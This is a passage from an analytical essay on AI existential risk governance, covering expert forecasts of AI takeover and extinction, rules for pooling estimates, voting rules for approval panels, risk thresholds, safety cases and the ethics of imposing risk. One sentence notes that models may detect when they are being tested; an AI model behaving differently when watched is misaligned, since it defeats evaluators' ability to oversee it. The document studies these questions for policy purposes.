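The estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. Christiano's 10 percent assumes some precautions, and he thinks the risk is significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of near 50 percent for three years in which the companies take no proactive steps. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI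 kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, expects it around 2050. These experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A panel member who accepted Christiano's timeline could therefore come much closer to his estimate of the risk.

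### Does the panel think AI reduces other risks?

The panel also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert puts this at 15 percent by 2100, compared with 10 percent for AI alone, which leaves about 5 percentage points for all other causes. With slow progress, the typical expert attributes roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI. An AI risk of 2 percent then implies a total of about 7 percent, again leaving about 5 points for other causes.

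On these figures, moving from slow to rapid progress adds 8 points of AI risk and removes almost none of the other risk. This counts against the argument that building more powerful AI would protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear war. But the subtraction is rough because the medians of separate questions don't necessarily add up, and the experts were comparing fast AI progress with slow AI progress rather than with no AI.

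The forecasts also don't isolate the effect of speed itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from politics. Voters may elect a party because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of hard times after its victory doesn't show that the party would cause them. Similarly, AI progress might be rapid because governments had neglected safety, and that neglect would be dangerous at any speed. A developer deciding whether to build needs to know what its own decision would cause, which is harder to forecast.

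### Who answers, and whether debate helps

Who is asked can affect an estimate of AI risk more than anything the respondents learn. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. The study of the event attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, small changes in the question, and more than two years of progress in AI. Epoch AI found that three quarters of entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave more than a 10 percent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

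Vague questions presumably also widen the spread of estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But people also disagree when the question is precise and they have months to discuss it.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers over four stages. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, the median expert still put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

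The institute then brought together people concerned about AI and skeptics to look for the source of their disagreement. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. They also looked for questions whose answers ought to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that answering one of the best would be expected to close the gap between them by about 1 percentage point out of 20. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that the skeptics mostly doubt the harm will come soon, and aren't confident that AI is harmless.

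So a developer can't expect discussion to produce an agreed estimate before its next training run. A developer with new evidence might come closer to agreement, because the tournament's participants argued mostly about material they could all already read.

Events seem to have done more than debate to bring the groups' views closer. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the expert panel and superforecasters rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. But they were rating AI's impact rather than its danger, and three quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. Waiting for events to settle the question of extinction is also a poor plan, because if extinction happened, it would be too late to act.

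### Three pooling rules

People who can't agree on an estimate can combine their estimates with a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one. The choice of rule can change the decision. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median answer of 5 percent is just below the 5.3 percent break-even, while their mean of 16.2 percent is about three times the break-even. Someone who treated these answers as estimates of the added AI risk could use the median to justify building or the mean to justify stopping.

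In practice, people often choose a figure by judgement. Roussel and colleagues, for example, needed a single risk for their model of the race between states. They cite median forecasts of extinction around 5 percent, a finding that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of comparable disasters, and an earlier survey's 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. They settle on 15 percent, which is reasonable for a catastrophe broader than extinction, but another team could have chosen 5 or 30 percent from the same evidence.

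Suppose five experts put the added AI risk at 0.5, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The *average* is the sum divided by five, or 15.3 percent. The *median* is the middle estimate, 5 percent.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20 percent risk has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule multiplies the five experts' odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

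Pooled odds = (0.00503 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.0582

Pooled risk = 0.0582 / (1 + 0.0582) = 5.5%

The table shows the three pooling rules alongside the lowest individual estimate, which determines the outcome when any of the five can build alone. The last two columns show the results if one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Pooled risk | Verdict at a break-even of 5.3% | If the lowest estimate were 0.01% | If the highest estimate were 99% |
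|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.3% | Stop | 15.2% | 25.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.5% | Stop | 2.6% | 12.7% |
| Median | 5% | Go | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest | 0.5% | Go | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A developer would stop if it used the average or the odds method, and proceed if it used the median or the lowest estimate. The experts' estimates are the same in every row, so choosing the rule is part of making the decision. A developer that announced "we followed the experts" would tell the public very little unless it had named the rule before seeing the estimates.

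There are good reasons to prefer the average here. If one of the five experts is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance of catastrophe is the average, 15.3 percent, and building would lower humanity's overall chance of survival from 0.90 to about 0.80. One pessimist contributes 10 of the 15.3 points, but leaving that person out only lowers the average to 6.6 percent, which is still above the break-even. The average falls below the break-even, and so supports building, only if the expert who said 20 percent is also left out.

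The odds method handles new evidence better. Suppose the experts learn of a test result that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each should double their odds. With the odds method, the pooled risk rises to 10.4 percent whether they pool before or after learning the result. With the average, it rises to 26.5 percent if they pool first and then update the pooled figure, but only to 22.5 percent if each updates first. It seems wrong for the answer to depend on the order.

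However, the odds method is very sensitive to small differences between low estimates. If the most optimistic expert had said 0.3 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the pooled risk would have been 5.0 percent and the decision would have been to go ahead. If that expert had said zero, the pooled risk would have been zero, whatever the other four thought. I doubt many people can tell a risk of 0.3 percent from one of 0.5 percent, especially for superintelligence.

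The median is the hardest to manipulate, because an expert can't move it by exaggerating. It was also much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast in the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. It would still be 5 percent whether the two highest estimates were 6 and 7 percent or 90 and 99 percent.

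All three rules can also go wrong when people have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start with a risk estimate of 10 percent, and each independently finds evidence that halves the odds. Each then estimates about 5.3 percent, and all three rules give a combined estimate of 5.3 percent. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would halve the odds twice, to about 2.7 percent. Experts who exchange evidence can therefore do better than a formula that uses only their estimates.

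Estimates of the break-even also need to be pooled, because they depend on how much AI would reduce the other risks. If the break-even is 2.2 percent, as calculated earlier for a small reduction, using the median also leads to a decision to stop. If it is 10 percent, the figure for complete removal, the odds method leads to a decision to proceed. A panel that estimates only the AI risk leaves the rest of the net-risk judgement to whoever commissioned it.

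### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't settle what to do if people want different things, as Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 percent for people now alive showed.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that people's disagreements about facts and values can matter even when everyone favours the same decision, because the disagreements may happen to cancel out. He called such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

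For example, suppose two members of a company's board both vote to build. The first wants to minimise existential risk and puts the added AI risk at 3 percent. The second puts it at 50 percent but cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive. If both adopted the average of their estimates, 26.5 percent, the second would still vote to build but the first would vote against. Their agreement depended on a factual disagreement that neither had noticed, or that perhaps both had preferred not to discuss.

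Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a simpler example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each values winning at +1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and thinks he has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 0.4 by fighting. But they can't both have a 90 percent chance of winning, and their combined payoff is −4 whoever wins. A friend who knew this would have no reason to approve of the duel just because both men wanted it.

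Two AI developers can agree to race in much the same way. Suppose each values winning at +10, losing at −10 and a mutual pause at 0. Racing also carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that each values at −30. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, its expected payoff from racing is:

0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) − 0.1 × 30 = +0.6

Both therefore prefer the race to a mutual pause. If they are in fact evenly matched, each can expect to lose 3. If one is right about its 70 percent chance, the other can expect to lose 6.6. Their expected payoffs add up to −6 under any single forecast, so no forecast makes the race good for both.

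Inspectors could help countries caught in a prisoner's dilemma agree to a pause, but they would not help two developers who both expect to win, because neither wants a pause. Such developers would need better evidence about who is ahead. If China's leaders are as confident of winning as President Trump is, both governments may prefer to race, even though at least one of them will be wrong about winning.

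Unlike the duellists, who mostly endanger themselves, the developers endanger everyone else as well, so their agreement counts for even less. A race can also differ from a duel in its benefits. If these were large enough and widely shared, two developers who agreed on their chances of winning might both still favour racing, and their agreement would then be genuine.

Gilboa and his colleagues concluded that a society needs to follow a unanimous preference only when its members assign the same probabilities to the events that matter for the choice, because unanimity can otherwise rest on contradictory beliefs. They proved that, under this weaker requirement and the standard assumptions about rational choice, the society's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of theirs. This is another argument for averaging, but the proof doesn't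 determine how much weight each person should get, so an average that gave the most optimistic developer nearly all the weight would still meet the requirement.

Agreement to slow down can be spurious too. A survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may fear extinction, while others may think extinction very unlikely but want more time to deal with unemployment or fraud. These concerns are compatible, so the majority may well be genuine, but it could split once somebody had to decide what would justify speeding up again.

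### How far to trust the forecasters

A study of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). Those forecasts looked hours to years ahead, and people could check them afterwards. A skeptic could still object that pooling forecasts is pointless if none of the forecasters can predict an unprecedented event.

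Their record on AI is much worse. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. That summer, according to Alexander, top forecasters had given it a 5 percent chance of doing so within the year.

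People also can't improve the estimates by listening only to the forecasters who have been most accurate so far. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and accuracy on these had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on existential risk. Individual forecasters even failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, a rule that would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened.

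Being good at predicting technology may not be enough to estimate AI risk well. Nardo (2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*) argues that the people who foresaw AI's technical progress did much worse at predicting politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will turn out. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on whether governments step in, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and the government response.

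Still, forecasters' errors on AI have mostly come from repeatedly expecting progress to be slower than it was, and the expert panel thinks that faster progress means more risk. Anyone who accepts both points should lean towards the panel's 10 percent rather than its 2 percent. The adjustment should be modest, because forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how dangerous it is.

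The objection shows that a pooled estimate deserves little confidence. But it doesn't justify a developer relying on its own estimate instead, because that is also a forecast of an unprecedented event, usually by a forecaster with no published record.

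## Voting rules for a decision to proceed

People who can't agree on the size of a risk can still vote on whether to take it, but they need a rule for how many must approve. Under a k-of-n rule, a project goes ahead if at least k of the n voters say yes. If k is 1, any voter can start the project alone, and if k equals n, any voter can block it.

The voting rule determines whose estimate decides the outcome. A majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. At a break-even of 5.3 percent, the five experts in the pooling example would vote three to two to build, and a rule requiring four votes would stop them.

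*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the two extremes. In a polyarchy, such as a market of independent firms, a project goes ahead if anyone accepts it, whereas in a hierarchy every level has to accept it. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and also more of the bad ones. With two judges, the systems differ only over projects that one judge likes and the other dislikes, so the better system depends on whether those projects are worth having.

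### Five judges

The same reasoning applies to larger panels. Raising the requirement from three votes to four changes the outcome only for projects that get exactly three.

The five independent judges from the earlier tables each have an 84.1 percent chance of rejecting a harmful project worth −1 and the same chance of approving a good one worth +1. A yes vote is therefore 5.3 times as likely for a good project as for a harmful one (0.841/0.159), and a no vote is 5.3 times as likely for a harmful one, so a yes and a no cancel out. If the two kinds of project are equally common, a three-to-two vote in favor leaves one yes vote over, and the odds are 5.3 to 1 that the project is good. A four-to-one vote in favor leaves three, and the odds are 5.3 × 5.3 × 5.3, or about 149 to 1.

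The panel should turn down projects with three votes in favor only if approving a harmful project is more than 5.3 times as bad as refusing a good one. For projects with four votes in favor, the threshold rises to 149 times.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a harmful project | Chance of refusing a good project | When this rule is best: a wrongful approval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | less than 1/149 as bad as a wrongful refusal |
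| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% | 1/149 to 1/5.3 as bad |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1/5.3 to 5.3 times as bad |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% | 5.3 to 149 times as bad |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 149 to about 4,200 times as bad |

Frontier developers mostly work under the rule in the first row. On these assumptions, that rule is best only if a harmful AI project does less than 1/149 as much damage as missing a good one.

The right rule also depends on how common harmful projects are. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, proved that a committee should require more votes when it faces a worse mix of projects. If nine projects in ten were harmful, requiring four votes would be better than requiring three once a wrongful approval was 0.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Requiring unanimity would be better than requiring four votes once a wrongful approval was about 17 times as bad.

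For AI, how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal depends largely on how long the refusal lasts. In the earlier example, building at a true AI risk of 8 percent lowered humanity's chance of survival by 2.6 percentage points, which is about 210 million expected deaths among people now alive. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by a year leads to about 6 million deaths. The wrongful approval is then about 35 times as bad, so the panel should require four votes. If a refusal lasted ten years, the ratio would fall to 3.5 and a majority would be enough. Anyone who also counts future generations will get a much higher ratio, possibly above 4,200. At that ratio, even five yes votes are not enough, because five such judges will unanimously approve about one in 10,000 harmful projects. The panel would need more judges or better evidence.

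Stricter rules also block good projects. A five-judge panel that requires four votes refuses nearly one good project in five. A larger panel can reduce both errors. If ten of fifteen judges have to approve, a harmful project passes about 0.001 percent of the time and a good one is refused only 2.2 percent of the time. Both rates are lower than those of a five-judge panel that requires unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the required proportion should be closer to a simple majority when judges are equally prone to both errors. They also stress that each extra evaluation costs money. It may also be hard to find fifteen competent teams who can judge a frontier model independently.

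### Shared errors and strategic votes

Shared errors weaken strict rules more than loose ones. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five approve a harmful project rises from 0.01 percent to about 1.5 percent, and the chance that at least four do rises from 0.28 to 4.7 percent. Yet the case for requiring unanimity gets stronger, because four approvals with correlated errors are weaker evidence against one dissent. Unanimity now beats a four-vote rule once a wrongful approval is about 6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, compared with 149 times for independent judges. But a unanimous yes is also much weaker evidence that the project is not harmful. It justifies going ahead only if a wrongful approval is less than about 39 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, compared with 4,200 times for independent judges.

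The error rates also assume that judges vote as their own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why jurors might not do so under a unanimity rule. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, in which case they have probably seen signs of guilt. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict as well. When jurors reason this way, the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury grows. Likewise, a judge who has seen a worrying test result could vote to approve an AI project because she assumes that her four trusted colleagues have seen more reassuring evidence.

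The developer discussed earlier became more cautious by considering when its choice would be decisive, but a judge who reasons the same way here becomes less cautious. Sah and Stiglitz argued that committee members do best by voting according to their own information, but they compared this only with voting against that information, not with voting yes regardless of it.

In Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many members of three- and six-person juries voted guilty against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous, but juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used a larger jury, also found less strategic voting than the theory predicts. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that jurors can have good reason to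 vote honestly if they can talk first or if deadlock can lead to a mistrial. Unanimity performs best under those conditions.

Under a unanimity rule, the temptation to vote strategically depends on whether judges accept the reason for the rule. With four honest colleagues in favour, the odds are 149 to 1 that the project is good, despite the doubter's own evidence. The doubter will still vote no if they think wrongly approving a project is more than 149 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, which is also when unanimity is the right rule. If somebody imposes unanimity on judges who think a wrongful approval is less bad than that, a doubter will be tempted to vote yes against their own evidence.

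A compromise is to let a majority decide but give each judge a veto. A judge with mild doubts can then vote no without blocking the project, and keep the veto for serious evidence of danger. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proves that such rules do better than the usual forms of unanimity. For AI, though, judges would have to use the veto sparingly, or the rule would work like unanimity.

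### Who writes the question, and how often

The result of a vote on whether to build can depend on which alternative is on the ballot, even if no voter's views change. In the earlier example of a developer unsure whether the AI risk was 1 or 8 percent, building at once was better than never building but worse than waiting for research. A panel of perfect judges would therefore approve building at once if the alternative were "never", but reject it if the alternative were "in five years, if research shows it is safe".

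The default also matters, because a supermajority requirement protects people from a dangerous project only if it applies to starting the project. If a law let a project go ahead unless four of five judges objected, two supporters would be enough, and a harmful project would pass 18.1 percent of the time.

Firms in Sah and Stiglitz's model never evaluate the same project twice, but an AI developer that is refused can change a few safeguards and apply again. If each application went to a fresh panel with independent errors, a harmful project would have a 27 percent chance of being approved at least once in ten applications under majority rule, and a 2.7 percent chance if approval required four votes. The same judges looking at the same evidence would mostly repeat their answer, so the danger arises when the judges are replaced or the developer waits for the mood to change.

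Banning second votes would be a mistake, because they also allow good projects to pass after a wrongful rejection. If a project needs four votes and the developer may appeal once to a fresh panel, harmful projects pass 0.55 percent of the time and good ones fail only 3.3 percent of the time. A single majority vote approves good projects slightly more often, but it approves harmful ones more than five times as often.

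Unlimited appeals are safer if each panel knows about the earlier votes and counts them. A project that loses by one vote to four and then wins by four to one has five votes on each side, so the second panel's approval shouldn't be enough for it to proceed. In Sah and Stiglitz's model of polyarchy, firms can't tell whether another firm has already rejected a project unless firms label the projects they reject. Governments would have the same problem if a developer refused by one applied to another, and a shared register of refusals would be a simple way to solve it.

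Dividing a project into small steps can also defeat a strict rule. Suppose a developer divides a project worth −1 into ten steps worth −0.1 each, and the judges' errors about each step are as large as their errors about the whole. Each step has a 14 percent chance of getting four votes, compared with 0.28 percent for the undivided project. Dividing the project makes the average harm about fifty times as large. The effect is weaker if judges can assess a small step more accurately than a large one. The simplest remedy is for the panel to vote on the whole programme before voting on the steps.

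### Agreeing on a maximum risk

A vote leaves each judge to decide how much risk is worth taking. An alternative is to agree in advance on a maximum acceptable risk and make developers show that they are below it. Developers then can't argue afterwards that the benefits justified a higher risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes limits of this kind that other industries already use. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

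AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much risk it poses, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for risk. A model with a given hacking ability is more dangerous when hospitals and power stations have weak defences.

One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes closer to a limit on risk. The company promises to stop development if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" and the company can't mitigate the danger. The word "uniquely" creates a large exception, because the promise no longer applies once a rival has released a model that enables the same attack.

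Ziosi and colleagues describe how companies increasingly measure the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. Total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If a rule allows each new model to add half a percentage point to the risk of the last, ten models can add about 5 points. Similarly, five developers who each stay just below a separate 1 percent limit can create a combined risk of about 4.9 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each would have to stay near 0.2 percent. The limit therefore has to apply to all developers' combined risk, and somebody has to divide it among them.

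Developers then have to show that they meet the limit. In the earlier example, their estimates of AI risk had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With errors that large, even a developer that estimated zero risk could not rule out a true risk of up to 4.4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so no developer could show that it met a limit of 1 percent.

Testing alone can't show that the risk of human extinction is low, because nobody can run trials of extinction. Even for ordinary failures, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per trial. Engineers who study rare disasters break them into steps and estimate the probability of each, as the US Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear power in 1975. This works best when they can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder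 for an AI with very broad abilities.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two proposals for modeling AI risk. The first follows particular scenarios from the attempt to the harm. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a deadly pathogen, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. If an AI model doubles that chance, the yearly risk rises from about 1 percent to about 2 percent. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can include defences as well as attacks, and a government could order an audit or pause when the calculated risk crosses a set limit. But the standard version can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to new defences.

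Both methods lack good data. Models may detect that they are being tested, and records of past cyberattacks rarely show whether AI was used. As more attackers use AI, researchers also have fewer attacks without it for comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls limits based on assessed risk promising, but warns that developers may not know what effects their models have after release, especially if anyone can download the models. Experts have to fill the gaps with their own estimates, so the disagreement that made a vote necessary also affects the calculation. Jackson and colleagues also focus on deliberate misuse and cover only parts of the risk of losing control of AI, which is central to the existential danger.

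Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what counts as state of the art.

Someone also has to judge whether a developer has proved its case, and a panel could do this using one of the voting rules above. Developers usually present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that under time pressure, and with AI writing more of the documents, a convincing safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their own understanding, for instance by predicting how the system would behave and listing what they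 don't understand. They haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers. Without a check like this, five judges could all miss the same flaw in a well-written safety case and approve it.

Until risk can be measured better, a strict limit with a serious burden of proof would amount to a pause. That is a strong objection for anyone who thinks delay will cause more deaths than it prevents, and they could reasonably prefer a looser limit or a vote. But a developer who can't tell a risk of zero from a risk of 4 percent also can't tell whether the risk is below 2.2 percent, the break-even point for AI that would only slightly reduce other risks to humanity.

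## Whether a private risk estimate can justify a risk to everyone

An accurate estimate of a risk doesn't obviously give a developer the right to impose that risk on others. In the first worked example, a developer adds a 3 percent AI risk but raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.90 to about 0.92, because AI that goes well halves the other dangers. Even if the developer's estimate is exactly right, it has exposed eight billion people to a 3 percent chance of catastrophe without asking them.

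The Manhattan Project faced a similar question before the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of its physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their report called for more work. The test went ahead in secret. Scientists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. But getting the answer right doesn't seem to have given the project's leaders the authority to risk everyone's life, since they weren't certain of it at the time.

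Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers refuse. Häggström points out that the taxi driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

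A developer making the net-risk argument offers people safety, which is worth much more than five minutes. The taxi would be a better comparison if an approaching fire made jumping the safest option. Even then, the driver could ask the passengers first unless the fire was very close.

### Why everyone's consent is too much to ask

A patient can refuse a treatment even if the doctor is sure it would help. If a developer needed the same consent from everyone it put at risk, a single refusal would stop it. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03 percent.

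This problem also arises outside AI. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, points out that every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. If driving required everyone's consent, any one person could forbid it, and citizens would block each other in "a society of stalemates". Häggström uses Hansson's work to set out a dilemma. Giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress, but anything less isn't informed consent, because people can't opt out.

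Under informed consent, people also accept or refuse a finished proposal. A patient can at least ask about other treatments, but people who can only approve or reject a company's next model have no say in whether someone should build it later or with different safeguards.

Scientists who study ways of cooling the planet have considered a weaker standard. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) quotes the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for such work. The principles would require researchers, wherever possible, to notify and consult the people their research affects, and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. Because consent is only an ideal, one person's refusal wouldn't block the research. AI companies could also notify and consult the public, but consultation alone wouldn't entitle them to go ahead.

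Another approach starts from a right not to be endangered. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk alone violates them. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive, but a higher limit needs a justification. Nozick thought one would be hard to find in a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights.

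In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson treats freedom from risks imposed by others as a right that other considerations can sometimes outweigh. It is hard to say when they do. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and a developer that actually lowers everyone's total risk comes closer to passing them than most people who impose risks.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson suggests that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, Anna and Ben may both drive, even though each puts the other at risk, because both are better off than if neither could. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

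A developer that lowers total risk can show that everyone benefits, including a farmer in a country with no AI industry. It is harder to show that the exchange of risks is equitable. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. A developer's leaders decide on the risk, benefit from it and also bear it, since they too would die in an AI-caused extinction. The farmer bears the same risk without deciding on it or owning shares in the company.

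Reciprocity is also a poor justification for existential risks. A town can survive if everyone in it drives. But suppose five developers each claim the right to add a separate 3 percent risk because the others have done so. The total AI risk is then about 14 percent, and humanity's chance of survival falls to about 82 percent, even if AI halves the other dangers. Developers can't all have this right equally, so somebody would have to decide which of them may use it.

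### A benefit to each person

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts two principles. Under the *collectivist* principle, someone may impose a risk on a person if a benefit to anyone outweighs it. Most risk analysis follows this principle, but it can allow a few people to be sacrificed for the convenience of many. The *individualist* principle requires that the benefit to the person at risk outweigh the risk, which can let a small minority block progress.

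A developer that correctly expects to lower extinction risk seems to satisfy even the individualist principle. Extinction kills everyone, so making it less likely should make each person safer. Someone who builds AI to speed up economic growth can't make this argument, because some people at risk may gain nothing from the growth.

But the benefit to each person depends on how long they have left to live. In the worked example, the other risks come gradually over fifty years, whereas the AI risk comes mostly at the start. Suppose the developer builds now, and AI that goes well halves the yearly danger immediately. A person's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe during their lifetime is then:

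| Years the person has left | Without new AI | With new AI (3% added risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 30 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 92.2% |

The developer makes people less safe if they have less than about 29 years left to live, which is roughly everyone over fifty. A developer can therefore be right that its decision reduces net risk and still make perhaps two billion people less safe. Many of them may not mind, because they care about their grandchildren or because AI might cure the diseases they would otherwise die of. But a developer that justifies the risk by pointing to cures is offering people longer lives in return for more danger, and some would decline.

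### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an action is wrong if it breaks any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to an individual, so they can't add up small benefits to millions of others. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The test therefore forbids killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

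Scanlon's followers disagree about risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes the philosopher Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of their legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

Frick assesses each child's complaint *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. A 0.1 percent chance of death is a smaller burden than certain paralysis of a leg, so he chooses the risky vaccine, as a parent who cared about only one of the children would. Other contractualists assess complaints *ex post*, by the harms they expect people to end up suffering. About a thousand children will die from the risky vaccine, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so they choose the vaccine that causes paralysis.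 Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

Frick's view is the most favourable to the developer. He argues that people should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than every other option does. The principle therefore supports building now only if that gives everyone better prospects than waiting or building with stronger safeguards, not just better prospects than never building. In the earlier example, where five years of research would reveal the risk, waiting was the better choice, so the principle wouldn't support building at once.

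The ex post view seems stricter, but it gives a strange result for extinction. Endörfer considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Somebody will almost certainly get hurt, and on a strict ex post view that person's complaint is enough to forbid air travel. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to 100 percent. If the AI has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction and a 97 percent chance of killing nobody, extinction isn't foreseeable in this sense. Endörfer allows that even an ex post view might then discount people's complaints, although the expected number of deaths is 240 million. Endörfer designed the test for routine activities like flying, and it shouldn't be used to excuse a single risk that everyone shares.

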